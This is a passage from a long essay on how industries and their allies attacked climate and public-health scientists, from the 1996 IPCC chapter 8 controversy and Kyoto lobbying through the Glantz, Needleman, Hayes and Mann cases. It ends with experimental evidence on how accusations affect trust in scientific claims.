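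The trade paper *Energy Daily* reported the accusation on 22 May, and a *Washington Times* editorial followed two days later, according to RealClimate, a site run by climate scientists. On 3 June Santer sent his fellow authors an email, *Revisions to Chapter 8* (1996), to warn them of "very serious allegations". In *Hot Politics*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute suggested that politics had driven the IPCC's finding. John Schlaes, the coalition's director, told Physics Today that the changes had altered the context of the report and that "words are important".

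On 12 June 1996 the *Wall Street Journal* published Frederick Seitz's article "A Major Deception on Global Warming". Seitz wrote that he had never witnessed a more "disturbing corruption of the peer-review process", and that Santer would have to take responsibility for the unauthorised changes. Seitz had neither attended the IPCC meetings nor contacted Santer or anyone else at the IPCC. Most readers would have known him as a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, but he was not a climate scientist.

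Santer and about forty other scientists and IPCC officials replied that the rules had required him to respond to the comments made at Madrid. The *Journal* cut their letter before printing it on 25 June. *An Open Letter to Ben Santer*, in the bulletin of the American Meteorological Society, later showed what the editors had removed. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chairman, and the two heads of the working group also wrote to the *Journal*, quoting the US government's review, which had called it "essential" for the authors to modify the chapter after the discussion in Madrid. The *Journal* printed only a short extract from their letter.

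*Nature*'s editors judged the coalition's analysis politically motivated and mostly false, but conceded that the changes might have caused a subtle shift in favour of the report's broad conclusions. This seems fair. Singer went much further in a July letter to the *Journal*, saying that somebody had tampered with the chapter for political purposes, but he offered no evidence of the motive.

### Did the authors break the rules?

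The coalition argued that nothing in the IPCC's rules allowed anyone to change a chapter after governments had accepted it. Houghton had announced the coming changes at the end of the Madrid meeting, after midnight, when most delegates had left and the rest had been told that the building would close at one o'clock. The coalition also noted that some chapters in the other two parts of the assessment had concluding sections, so uniformity was a weak reason to remove this chapter's.

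Edwards and Schneider found that the rules neither allowed nor prohibited changes after acceptance. The rules required authors to take account of comments, including those made at the final meeting, but did not define when a chapter was finished. The coalition's reading was therefore possible, but Santer's was more natural, because it would make little sense to collect comments in Madrid and then forbid the authors to act on them. None of the 96 countries represented in Madrid supported the complaint. The coalition also said that the full IPCC had accepted the old text, but Edwards and Schneider write that Santer finished the revisions before the full panel met in Rome in mid-December and accepted the assessment.

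Schneider had signed Santer's letter, so he was judging a dispute in which he had already taken sides. His co-author Paul Edwards, who studies the history of climate science, had not, and their main criticism was of the IPCC. They argued that an organisation whose findings affect whole industries should not leave it unclear when a text is final.

Nierenberg's conduct over the acid rain report raised a similar question, and he and Santer should be held to the same standard. Oreskes and Conway say that Nierenberg allowed changes to his panel's summary without the other members' knowledge. Santer consulted his co-authors, and a senior official had announced the changes, though late at night. But nobody reviewed the final wording again, and the governments that had accepted the chapter in Madrid did not get a list of the changes. That part of the coalition's complaint had merit, but it supports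 a charge of loose procedure and falls well short of fraud.

The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, who wrote about the affair in 1999, was struck by how readily each side explained the other's behaviour as a conspiracy. The contrarians believed the scientists were serving a political programme, and the scientists believed the contrarians were serving the energy industry. The scientists had more evidence for their view, since the coalition did write and circulate the accusation that others repeated, while no comparable document has emerged showing that Santer received political instructions.

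In 1999 the IPCC revised its procedures. Apart from minor editing, authors may now change an accepted chapter only to make it consistent with the approved summary, and they have to list the changes in writing. The IPCC also assigned review editors to each chapter. As the climate scientist Andrew Dessler explains in *The Fix Is Still In* (2026), these editors check that the authors have answered every comment, either by changing the text or by giving a valid reason not to.

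These reforms did not end the accusation against Santer. He spent most of the summer of 1996 answering it, and he answered it again on RealClimate (2010) after the journalist Fred Pearce repeated it. A few months earlier, someone had stolen and published emails by Michael Mann and other climate scientists.

### What defeated the Kyoto Protocol

The attack on chapter 8 failed in its immediate aim. At a UN meeting in Geneva in July 1996, the American official Tim Wirth quoted the new assessment at length and announced that the United States would support binding targets. One IPCC official told Brulle that the coalition's effort had been "totally ineffective". BP left the coalition that October.

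The coalition did better with its other two arguments. In July 1997, after heavy lobbying by the coalition, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that spared developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The coalition and its allies then launched a $13 million advertising campaign with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work." Accepting that argument did not require rejecting anything in chapter 8. American negotiators agreed to the Kyoto Protocol in December, but President Clinton never submitted it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush withdrew in March 2001. White House staff credited the coalition with influencing the decision in talking points they prepared for a meeting with it that June.

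Brulle told Grist that the coalition had achieved "enormous success" on a small budget. Much of that seems to have come from arguments about money and fairness, which would have been persuasive even if nobody had doubted the science. But the economic case was also selective. In 1998 the coalition circulated a commissioned estimate that the treaty would cost a family of four $2,700. Paul Bernstein, who wrote several of its economic studies, later said that he and his colleagues had deliberately not examined the full cost of doing nothing.

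Most of the big oil and car companies had left the coalition by 2000. In Bramoullé and Orset's model, an industry stops paying for doubt when scientists become too certain. That may be why BP left, but a coalition official said many of the others left because they thought the treaty was dead and had stopped worrying about it. The coalition disbanded in January 2002.

### Robert Watson's defeat in 2002

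By then Robert Watson, the atmospheric scientist who had defended the ozone findings before Congress in 1995, was chairman of the IPCC. In February 2001, about two weeks after Bush took office, ExxonMobil lobbyist Randy Randol sent the White House a memo about American officials and scientists involved in climate policy. One of its questions was "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?" The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, obtained the memo under the Freedom of Information Act and released it in April 2002.

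That same month Watson stood for a second term. The Bush administration declined to support him and backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist. The member governments elected Pachauri by 76 votes to 49.

ExxonMobil asked for Watson's removal, and the administration later helped to bring it about. It is unknown whether the request caused the decision. The administration already disagreed with Watson over Kyoto and might have dropped him anyway, and more than a year passed between the memo and the vote. Pachauri also needed the votes of dozens of other governments, and many developing countries wanted one of their own as chairman for the first time. But Randol had also recommended a congressional staff member, Harlan Watson, for the administration's climate team, and he became its chief climate negotiator in 2001. This suggests that the White House was at least receptive to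 the company's advice.

The IPCC's conclusion about the cause of recent warming grew stronger after Pachauri replaced Watson as chairman. In the 2001 assessment, the authors had judged it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming, and in 2007 they judged it "very likely". A chairman has limited influence on the findings because each assessment has hundreds of authors and goes through several rounds of review.

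### The Energy Department's report of 2025

On 29 July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a report on greenhouse gases by five researchers whom the energy secretary, Chris Wright, had picked. The specialist publication Carbon Brief says they wrote it in two months, while The Japan Times (2025) says four. An IPCC assessment takes several years. The administration wanted the report as scientific support for withdrawing the 2009 "endangerment finding", the Environmental Protection Agency's conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. American climate regulation had depended heavily on it.

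Dessler and the climate scientist Robert Kopp organised dozens of colleagues to review the report within the department's 30-day comment period. The resulting *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (2025) ran to about 450 pages. In it, Dessler and Kopp wrote that the department's report failed to represent how much the evidence of harm had grown since 2009. The reviewers said that the report's five authors had quoted studies selectively, left out contrary results and made simple errors. The department told Inside Climate News that its own scientists had reviewed the report internally and that it wanted a more thoughtful conversation about climate science (*Dozens of Scientists Call DOE Climate Report 'Fundamentally Incorrect'*).

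Two of the five authors welcomed the criticism. Steven Koonin, a physicist, said it looked like exactly the sort of discussion he had hoped for. Judith Curry, a climatologist, called the review comprehensive and joked that it had taken only 30 days, which weakened the complaint about haste. But she also said, after skimming it, that she had seen nothing to change the report's conclusions, DeSmog reported in *Scores of Climate Experts Condemn Trump Climate Report as 'Junk Science'*. When the American Meteorological Society accused the department of relying on an unrepresentative group of experts, she replied in *DOE Climate Assessment Report* (2025) that the society's executive committee had no recognisable climate scientists.

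Dessler and Kopp compare the 2025 report to the tobacco industry's methods. The comparison is unfair in some ways, because everyone knew who had sponsored and written the report, and the authors had held their views for years. But their sincerity does not rule out the problem that Holman and Bruner identified in drug research, where a sponsor could get the result it wanted by choosing honest scientists whose approach led there. Wright chose five people with a record of disagreeing with mainstream climate science. They wrote the whole report, whereas Singer's dissent from the 1984 acid rain report appeared in an appendix.

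On 30 January 2026, federal judge William Young ruled that the department had broken the law in how it set up the group. Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026) reports that he found the five researchers were a federal advisory committee, which the law requires to work openly and have a balanced membership. The ruling had little practical effect. The Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* records that Young considered the government's later disclosure of the group's records a sufficient remedy, and that he dismissed the Environmental Protection Agency from the case.

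In November 2026 Dessler wrote that one of the five authors had told him of a revised report that responds to the criticisms. He argued that the revision would mean little unless an independent editor judged whether the authors had really answered their reviewers. The IPCC created that role after the dispute over chapter 8, but the department's first report had no such editor.

Attribution science is also under attack again. Researchers can now estimate how much climate change has worsened a flood or heatwave, which could help people who sue oil companies for damages. *Inside the campaign to discredit a key climate science report* (Hiar, Clark and Harvey, 2026) describes an effort by allies of the fossil fuel industry to undermine a major report on this research before courts can use it.

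### American authors and the IPCC in 2026

The second Trump administration has also withdrawn from the IPCC. In February 2025 it sent no delegation to the panel's meeting in China. Axios reported in *Universities team up to get U.S. scientists into IPCC* (2025) that NASA kept one of its scientists from attending and cut funding for a unit that supported IPCC authors. The State Department stopped nominating authors. On 7 January 2026 the White House announced that the United States would leave the panel.

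American scientists have continued to work with the IPCC without their government. Ten universities and the American Geophysical Union (AGU), a scientific society, took over the nominations in 2025 and put forward more than 280 people. In January 2026 the group said in a statement on AGU's *Call for Experts for Upcoming IPCC Work* that more than 70 Americans and US-based experts would keep their roles as authors, review editors and committee members. Katherine Calvin, whom the administration had fired as NASA's chief scientist, still co-chaired one of the IPCC's three working groups in 2025.

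The number of American authors fell from 210 in the assessment completed in 2014 to 46 in the current one, according to Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*. The administration may not be to blame for the whole decline. Pamela McElwee, who helped to run the nominations, says that as many Americans were nominated as in the previous cycle, and that having fewer American authors left room for others. Eco-Business reports in *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* that a record 42 per cent of the new authors work at institutions in the global south.

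Money is a more immediate problem. The United States gave the IPCC about $1.8 million in 2024, and the next largest donor, Germany, gave $383,000, according to E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*. In October 2026 the member governments met in Addis Ababa and failed to agree on a budget or, for the sixth time, on when to publish the next assessment. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) names India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia as the loudest supporters of waiting until after a 2028 UN review of climate action to publish the reports on climate impacts and on cutting emissions. These countries present this as a matter of what developing countries need, and some may mean it. A late assessment would leave the governments at that review without the newest evidence, even if nobody disputed its findings. Scientists working on the reports warned of the consequences in an open letter, according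 to Berwyn's *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (2026).

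## Complaints, subpoenas, stolen email and lawsuits against individual scientists

Benjamin Santer spent most of a summer answering newspaper articles, although nobody could compel him to. But a scientist has to respond to a misconduct complaint, a lawsuit or a subpoena (a legal order to hand over documents or testify), and that work starts long before anyone decides whether the accusation is true. In 2025, OpenAI served subpoenas on several of its nonprofit critics.

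A weak case costs money and will probably fail, so people who only want to win usually drop it, but those who want to occupy or frighten a scientist don't have that reason to stop. In most American lawsuits each side pays its own lawyers, so a scientist can win and still face a large bill. The other side's lawyers may also get to read years of the scientist's private messages. Many people who hear about an investigation never hear how it ended.

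These procedures also catch real fraud, and the public has a fair claim to see records of research it pays for. A failed complaint doesn't prove bad faith, since a sincere accuser can be wrong. We need evidence of who planned and paid for a complaint to find out whether an industry was behind it.

### Stanton Glantz and the cancer institute's grant

In 1990 Stanton Glantz, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, presented an estimate that secondhand smoke killed about 53,000 American non-smokers a year, 37,000 of them from heart disease. After he and William Parmley published the research in *Circulation*, the journal printed three critical letters. According to Landman and Glantz, the tobacco industry had generated all three, and only one disclosed this. The Tobacco Institute also paid a consultant $3,867 for a letter that the journal rejected. Glantz is describing his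 own case, but he and Landman rely mainly on the companies' documents.

In 1994 the National Cancer Institute, a federal agency, gave Glantz a three-year grant of $598,686 to study how campaigning affects tobacco policy. One of the study's five parts would compare tobacco companies' donations to state legislators with the legislators' behaviour on tobacco issues. Philip Morris then drafted an "Action Plan: Scientists" that named only one researcher, Glantz. The plan proposed writing to scientists' deans, running advertisements to embarrass them, and asking allies in Congress to object to their public funding. Philip Morris wanted health agencies to learn that "funding sloppy tobacco research is no longer 'cost-free.'"

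Landman and Glantz argue that the company carried out the plan, and they match its proposals with later events. Some of the matches don't work, including those with critical letters from 1991 and 1992. The plan mentions the Republican takeover of Congress, so it dates from November 1994 at the earliest.

The lobbyists' own memos are better evidence. In March 1995 a group called the 130/10 Club placed an advertisement against the grant in the *Washington Times* and asked readers to send it to Congress. The head of the American Smokers Alliance, which Philip Morris supported, ran the club, though a Philip Morris representative told *USA Today* that the company was not involved. In August the House passed a spending bill whose accompanying report opposed the grant. A Philip Morris memo written later that month included the question of who in the Senate might "push what we got in the House".

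John Porter, the Illinois Republican who chaired the subcommittee responsible, said that research on political donations was not cancer research. Someone could hold that view without prompting from a tobacco company. But Congress rarely intervened against a single grant that had passed peer review, and according to a Philip Morris memo from December 1995, Porter's office had given an assurance that the bill would block the money.

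Glantz learned of the plan to cut his funding through a staff member whose sister was an intern for a member of the subcommittee. He alerted colleagues, and 29 doctors and academics, including the former surgeon general C. Everett Koop, signed an advertisement defending him. The president of the American Cancer Society organised pressure on Porter in his home district. In April 1996 the cancer institute's director told the subcommittee that the institute had stopped paying for the research on donations. Glantz kept the full grant for his other work, and the American Cancer Society gave him $74,000 to finish the donations research.

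The next attack was a lawsuit. Glantz and Lisa Smith had reported in 1994 that smoking bans did not reduce restaurants' revenue. In 1997 the National Smokers Alliance, which a public relations firm had created for Philip Morris, paid an economist $10,000 to criticise the study. The journal's editor sent the critique to reviewers and then rejected it in scathing terms. Glantz and Smith published minor corrections that did not change their conclusions.

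The alliance's president then recruited members for a new group, Californians for Scientific Integrity, promising they would pay nothing and attend no meetings. In July 1997 the group sued the University of California and two state agencies, accusing Glantz of misrepresenting his data at taxpayers' expense. A court dismissed the suit in November because it had no legal basis, and the group lost its appeals. University staff spent a great deal of time producing documents and giving sworn testimony.

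### Herbert Needleman's hearing

Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist, studied lead by collecting children's baby teeth, because a blood test can miss exposure from years earlier. In 1979 he reported that Massachusetts children with more lead in their teeth scored, on average, five or six IQ points lower than similar children with less. Pitt Med (2001), his university's medical magazine, quotes Philip Landrigan, a professor of preventive medicine, calling Needleman a key figure in persuading the government to remove lead from petrol. According to Monforton (2017), those that attacked his work included DuPont and the Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives.

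Claire Ernhart, a psychologist, criticised the 1979 study in a journal in 1981 and before the Environmental Protection Agency in 1982. The agency reviewed the criticism and accepted Needleman's findings. According to an opinion column on Fox News, a company defending a toxic waste case hired Ernhart and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, in 1990, and the government hired Needleman. In 1991 the two psychologists accused Needleman of scientific misconduct in a complaint to the National Institutes of Health.

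In a profile printed with Needleman's *The Case of Deborah Rice* (2008), Liza Gross writes that the lawyer who filed the complaint worked for a firm with links to the Ethyl Corporation. The accusers' work as paid witnesses and their lawyer's connections are good reasons to suspect industry involvement. But they don't establish that a company paid for the complaint, and Ernhart had been making similar criticisms for ten years. The complaint could not have saved leaded petrol, since the United States had already removed most of the lead, but companies still faced expensive claims over contaminated land.

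The University of Pittsburgh, where Needleman worked, planned to hear the case in private. It refused to let him bring in outside experts but consulted people who had worked with his accusers, according to a passage from *Lead Wars* in Halpern's *Remembering Herb Needleman* (2017). Needleman sued the university, the faculty assembly voted unanimously for open hearings, and about 400 scientists supported him. Education Week (1992) reported that the university agreed to break with its policy. In May 1992, after a two-day hearing, the panel unanimously found no misconduct. The federal Office of Research Integrity reached the same conclusion in 1994.

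Investigators cleared Needleman of misconduct but found real faults in how he had reported his study. His supporters often say he was exonerated, which leaves out these faults. The university panel told him to correct published descriptions of his methods and give other researchers his full data. Federal investigators said he had misrepresented his work in several articles, according to Education Week's *Health Column* (1994). The Fox News column, which is hostile to Needleman, quotes a federal description of his results as "difficult to explain as honest error". Yet the university panel judged that his conclusions held up, and researchers in other countries found similar effects, so the complaint did not weaken the case that lead harms children.

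*Lead Wars* calls the investigation a "horrible" period for Needleman, when some colleagues avoided him for fear of being associated with him. His open hearing let him answer the charges in public. According to the citation for a later award, quoted in Valley News (2017), he won that right for other accused scientists too.

The toxicologist Deborah Rice had no such chance. In May 2007 the American Chemistry Council, a trade group, asked the Environmental Protection Agency to remove her as chair of a panel reviewing a fire retardant called deca. It argued that she was biased because she had urged Maine's legislature to phase out the chemical. By August the agency had dismissed her and deleted her comments from the panel's report. Needleman, a friend of Rice's, writes that the agency never examined the charge. It was reasonable to ask whether someone who had campaigned for a ban should chair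 the review, but the agency also routinely used chemical industry employees as reviewers.

### Syngenta's plans for Tyrone Hayes

The pesticide maker Syngenta kept notes on how it might discredit the biologist Tyrone Hayes, whom it attacked over atrazine. The notes became public through a lawsuit that an Illinois sanitary district brought in 2004 over atrazine in drinking water. EHN's *Syngenta's campaign to protect atrazine, discredit critics* (2013) describes hundreds of pages of memos, invoices and testimony that a court unsealed at the request of the newsroom 100Reporters.

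Hayes, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, began testing atrazine on frogs in 1997 with money from a company that later became part of Syngenta. He expected to find nothing, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Syngenta Harassed the Scientist Who Exposed Risks of its Herbicide Atrazine*. Instead he found signs that the chemical disrupted the frogs' sexual development. By his account, the company would not let him publish, so he repeated the work with other funding.

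In April 2005 Sherry Ford, then Syngenta's head of communications, noted possible responses to Hayes and ranked them by risk. They included offering him unlimited research money and investigating his wife. Ford also wrote that environmental groups would drop him if he were involved in a scandal, and that the company could "prevent citing of TH data by revealing him as non-credible".

Syngenta commissioned a psychological profile of Hayes, tracked his talks and arranged for trained critics to attend them. It also gave money to the Hudson Institute and asked an analyst there to write reports criticising him. It hired a detective agency to look into members of the government's scientific panel on atrazine. The company considered buying Hayes's name as an internet search term but apparently decided against it. In a memo, Syngenta denied pressing Duke University not to hire Hayes, but Ford testified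 that an employee had told a Duke dean about the company's dispute with him.

In 2010 Syngenta filed an ethics complaint with Berkeley and published emails in which Hayes had mocked its staff and used profanities and sexual taunts. The university found the complaint had no merit. The emails were genuine and their recipients had reason to object, but Hayes's behaviour was irrelevant to whether atrazine harms frogs. The company's allies had also baited him, EHN reports, and Ford wrote that a consultant had taped a call with him and "set him up".

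Hayes says he ended up paying up to 20 times as much as other researchers to run his laboratory, and that federal agencies rejected his grant applications despite top scores. He suspects Syngenta was responsible but has not shown it. Syngenta said it had "focused on the science and the facts" and that its own research had not reproduced his results. Other scientists have found that atrazine disturbs the sexual development of other amphibians. In 2012 Syngenta settled the water case for $105 million without admitting fault.

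### The "hockey stick" and Congress

In 1998 and 1999 Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes estimated past temperatures in the northern hemisphere from tree rings, corals and ice cores. Their graph looked like a hockey stick lying on its side, showing a slow decline over nine centuries and a sharp rise in the twentieth. The IPCC displayed it prominently in its 2001 assessment. Stephen McIntyre, a Canadian who had worked in mineral exploration, and the economist Ross McKitrick then criticised its statistics.

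One of their criticisms was correct. Mann and his colleagues used a method that finds the patterns accounting for most of the variation in a large set of records. The method normally measures each record's variation around its average over the full period, but Mann's team used its average for 1902 to 1980. If the two averages differ by *d*, the mean squared distance from the 1902 to 1980 average is the record's true variance plus *d*². A difference of one standard deviation therefore doubles the record's apparent variance. Such records get extra weight, so the altered method favours hockey-stick shapes. How much this changed the final graph was a separate question.

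In June 2005 Joe Barton, a Texas Republican who chaired the House energy committee, and a colleague wrote to the three scientists demanding their data, computer code and details of their research funding over their whole careers. Barton had received large donations from energy companies, but no document has emerged showing that a company asked for the letters. Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, objected that the letters seemed intended to intimidate the scientists. Mann replied to the committee and released his code.

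Boehlert asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the research. In June 2006 its panel, led by the climate scientist Gerald North, expressed high confidence that recent decades had been warmer than any comparable period in 400 years. The panel considered it plausible that they were the warmest in a thousand years, but had much less confidence in Mann's claims that the 1990s were the warmest decade of the millennium and 1998 the warmest year. It agreed that the choice of baseline was a mistake but found that the mistake had little effect on the final result. It also said that the uncertainties were larger than the original papers had suggested.

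Barton had meanwhile asked the statistician Edward Wegman for another review. Wegman supported the criticism of the statistics, and North told Congress that he did not dispute it. But Wegman did not show what the graph would look like with the error corrected. A journal later retracted a related paper by Wegman and his colleagues because it contained copied text.

Congress could therefore have got a useful answer, including criticism of Mann, without asking the three men to account for their careers. Democrats have since made similar demands for information about contrarian scientists' funding.

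### The emails from East Anglia

In November 2009, weeks before a UN climate summit in Copenhagen, someone posted more than a thousand emails and other files online, taken from the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit in Britain. The unit helped compile one of the main records of global temperature. Police concluded that the intruder had attacked the university's computers over the internet. They closed the case in 2012 without naming a suspect, and it is still unknown whether anyone paid for the theft.

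In the most quoted email, from 1999, the unit's director, Phil Jones, described using Mann's "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in the density of wood in some northern trees, which had stopped following thermometer readings after about 1960, but many readers thought he meant a fall in global temperatures. Jones had left the later tree-ring data out of a graph and substituted measured temperatures. Scientists had already discussed the mismatch in journals, but nobody could tell from the graph what he had done.

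The emails about openness were harder to defend. In 2008 Jones had asked Mann to delete messages about the latest IPCC assessment, after a member of the public had requested such correspondence under Britain's freedom of information law. The scientists had reason to feel harassed. In July 2009 the university received about sixty requests concerning the unit, many from McIntyre's readers. But the law entitled people to ask, and Jones and his colleagues had been resisting requests for years.

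| Inquiry | What it found | What it criticised |
|---|---|---|
| House of Commons science committee, March 2010 | Jones's scientific reputation was intact | The university had supported a culture of withholding information |
| Panel led by Lord Oxburgh, April 2010 | No deliberate scientific malpractice | The unit had worked too little with professional statisticians |
| Review led by Muir Russell, July 2010 | The scientists' rigour and honesty were not in doubt | They had consistently failed to be open enough, and the 1999 graph was misleading |
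| Penn State, Mann's employer, February and July 2010 | Mann had not committed misconduct | He had carelessly shared colleagues' unpublished papers |
| Inspector general of the US National Science Foundation, August 2011 | No evidence of research misconduct by Mann | Penn State had not interviewed his critics |

The University of East Anglia set up the Oxburgh and Russell inquiries itself, so critics reasonably complained that it was not neutral. But anyone could repeat one of the Russell team's tests. The team downloaded public weather station data, wrote its own program in less than two days, and got a warming trend much like the Climatic Research Unit's.

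Britain's information regulator said the university had mishandled requests, but the time limit for prosecuting anyone had passed. Jones stood aside during the inquiries and then returned to the unit. The Russell review reported more than six months after the summit ended, when researchers were already trying to measure whether the affair had changed public opinion.

### Virginia's attorney general

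In April 2010 Ken Cuccinelli, Virginia's Republican attorney general, used a law against defrauding taxpayers to demand records from the University of Virginia, where Mann had worked from 1999 to 2005. He was investigating five grants totaling about $466,000 and asked for Mann's correspondence with dozens of other scientists. McIntyre, probably Mann's best-known critic, called the demand repugnant.

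The university went to court. In August a judge set the demand aside because Cuccinelli had not explained what fraud Mann was supposed to have committed. The judge also found that the law did not cover four of the five grants, because they were federal. Cuccinelli tried again with a narrower demand and appealed. In March 2012 Virginia's Supreme Court ruled that the law did not let him make any such demand of a state university, so it did not have to decide whether Mann had done anything wrong. The university had spent more than half a million dollars of private money on the case.

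Cuccinelli acted as a public official, and nobody has produced evidence that a company directed him. A parallel attempt to get the emails had a clearer link to industry. In 2011 the American Tradition Institute, a group that campaigned against climate regulation, requested them under Virginia's public records law. Bankruptcy papers published in 2015 listed payments from the coal company Alpha Natural Resources to Christopher Horner, one of the lawyers involved, but did not show that the money was for pursuing Mann. In 2014 the state's Supreme Court let the university keep the emails private because the law exempted unpublished research records.

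### Mann's defamation suit

In 2012 Mann himself sued two writers and the organisations that published them. Penn State was in disgrace over its handling of Jerry Sandusky, a former assistant football coach convicted of sexually abusing children. Rand Simberg, writing for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, compared Mann to Sandusky and said that Mann had "molested and tortured data", according to Scientific American's *Embattled Climate Scientist Michael Mann Wins $1 Million in Defamation Lawsuit*. Mark Steyn repeated the comparison in *National Review* and called Mann's work fraudulent.

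The case took more than eleven years to reach a jury. In 2019 the US Supreme Court declined to stop it. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, writing that having to stand trial after a ruling that might violate the right to free speech "is no small burden", according to the Climate Litigation Database. Scientists who face weak lawsuits make much the same complaint. In 2021 a judge removed *National Review* and the institute from the case. Mann explained in *Update on NRO Defamation Litigation* (2025) that the magazine was not liable because Steyn was not its employee.

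*Michael Mann, a Leading Climate Scientist, Wins His Defamation Suit* (Erdenesanaa, 2024) reported that the jury found for Mann on 8 February 2024. The jury awarded him $1 in compensation from each writer, plus punitive damages of $1,000 from Simberg and $1 million from Steyn. As a public figure, Mann had to prove that the writers knew their statements were false or recklessly ignored the truth. The jurors evidently believed he had proved this, but that he had lost almost nothing that could be measured in money.

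In March 2025 the trial judge, Alfred Irving, cut the $1 million to $5,000. He also sanctioned Mann and his lawyers for showing the jury a chart that put the loss on one grant at $9.7 million, although they had earlier corrected the figure to $112,000. Irving upheld the sanctions in January 2026 and awarded Simberg $16,700 and Steyn $11,400 in costs, according to *Sanctions Award to Defendants in Mann v. Steyn Defamation Case* (2026), a blog post on the site of the libertarian magazine Reason. Irving wrote that Mann and his lawyers had "acted in bad faith".

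The defendants had also won legal fees under a local law meant to protect people from lawsuits over their speech, because courts had thrown out some of Mann's claims. Irving awarded about $530,000 to *National Review* and $477,000 to Simberg and the institute. In October 2025 the magazine gave up its award in return for Mann dropping his appeal against it. If the remaining orders stand, Mann will collect about $6,000 at most and owe about $505,000.

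The fees and the reduced damages may not stand, since Mann said in May 2025 that he would challenge both, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. In late January 2026 *Mann v. Steyn* (2026), an article on the conservative site Hot Air, described the case as finally ready for appeal. It also stated that the stolen emails had shown Mann "deeply involved in data manipulation schemes", although Penn State had cleared him of misconduct more than fifteen years earlier.

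Mann links the two organisations he sued to fossil fuel interests. But two commentators with strong opinions of their own wrote the posts, and the trial did not establish that any company had commissioned the posts. His opponents have asked who paid for his side. Roger Pielke Jr., a policy scholar who often disagrees with Mann, pointed to a 2012 Facebook post in which Mann sought donations to the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund in connection with the suit. PJ Media (2024), a site Simberg had written for, described the funder as a "dark money group".

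### Employers, funds and professional societies

Scott Mandia, who taught physical sciences at a community college, and Joshua Wolfe, an environmental photographer, started the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund in 2011, when Mann needed his own lawyer in the fight over his Virginia emails. A university's lawyers represent the university, which may prefer to settle or release documents that a scientist wants to keep private.

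The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund now helps other researchers. Its *August update* (2026) announced that Rachel Rothschild, a law professor who works on climate, had defeated a legal attack that the fund said was meant to intimidate her into silence. The fund also publishes guides to open-records laws, and its *Our 2026 Impact* (2026) describes growing momentum for holding the Trump administration to account for its treatment of science. The fund advocates for the people it defends, so it is not a neutral judge of their opponents' motives.

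Employers provided the most expensive protection. The University of California defended Glantz's work through two appeals, and the University of Virginia fought to protect Mann's records years after he had left. Both had more at stake than one professor's case, because other researchers would be less willing to work on a contested subject if any opponent could obtain their emails or sue over their findings. The University of Pittsburgh, however, made things worse for Needleman, who needed a lawsuit and the support of fellow professors and hundreds of outside scientists to get a fair hearing there.

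Professional societies could do things an employer could not. The American Cancer Society pressured a congressman in his own district and replaced the money Glantz had lost. The National Academy of Sciences could assess the hockey stick without having to judge Mann's honesty.

All four men were established professors with well-known work. Landman and Glantz warn that such attacks may discourage researchers at smaller institutions, who are less likely to have the support of a university legal department or a national charity. In a June 2026 interview with *Scientific American* (Thompson, *Michael E. Mann*, 2026), Mann called for universities, government institutions, scientific societies and the national academies to provide a permanent system for defending scientists under attack, especially young ones.

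## What attacks do to public trust and to scientists

In calling for a permanent system to defend scientists, Mann assumes that attacks on them do real harm. Syngenta's staff assumed so too when they hoped to stop people citing Tyrone Hayes by making him look "non-credible". Psychologists can test part of this assumption by showing people an accusation against a scientist and measuring what they then believe. The effects of a real campaign on public opinion or on the scientists are much harder to determine.

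### Which accusations work

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) ran the same experiment twice, first with 439 American college students and then with 199 adults from 39 states. Each person rated 12 unfamiliar or invented scientific claims from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). One claim was that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Six claims stood alone, and each of the other six came with a sentence making a different kind of attack on the research, the researcher or both.

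The table shows how much support fell on average, compared with the same claim presented alone. The effect size, in brackets, is that drop divided by its standard deviation, which measures how much the drop varied between participants. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect.

| What participants read about the study or scientist | Students: points lost (effect size) | Adults: points lost (effect size) |
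|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 (0.44) | 0.57 (0.39) |
| The scientist faked data in this study | 0.70 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.50) |
| The scientist faked data in an earlier study | 0.79 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.65) |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 (0.41) | 0.83 (0.58) |
| The scientist trained at a university with low standards | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.06) |
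| Colleagues consider the scientist sloppy | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.08) |

In an experiment by Barnes and colleagues, a conflict of interest did about as much damage as a real flaw in the study, although participants learned nothing about the data from it. Fraud in another study did as much damage as fraud in the study at issue. Charges of poor training and sloppiness had no reliable effect. The researchers suggest that people care more about a scientist's honesty and good intentions than about competence.

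The wording may also explain part of the difference. Participants read that an official investigation had established the fraud, but that the charge of sloppiness was only the opinion of unnamed colleagues. A documented case of incompetence might have done more harm.

Philip Morris chose to call research like Stanton Glantz's "sloppy." This evidence suggests the word would have had little effect on newspaper readers, but the company also aimed its plan at deans, other scientists and the agencies that funded the work. Barnes and colleagues mention an earlier study in which scientists judged a researcher's credibility much more by methods than by funding, so the charge could do more damage inside a university than outside it.

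In a real dispute many people have already taken sides, but the participants had no earlier opinions about the foot powder. They also never heard the scientist's reply, and they gave their ratings immediately. In a post about the study, Barnes and his co-authors asked others to repeat it with different methods.

### The stolen emails and the polls

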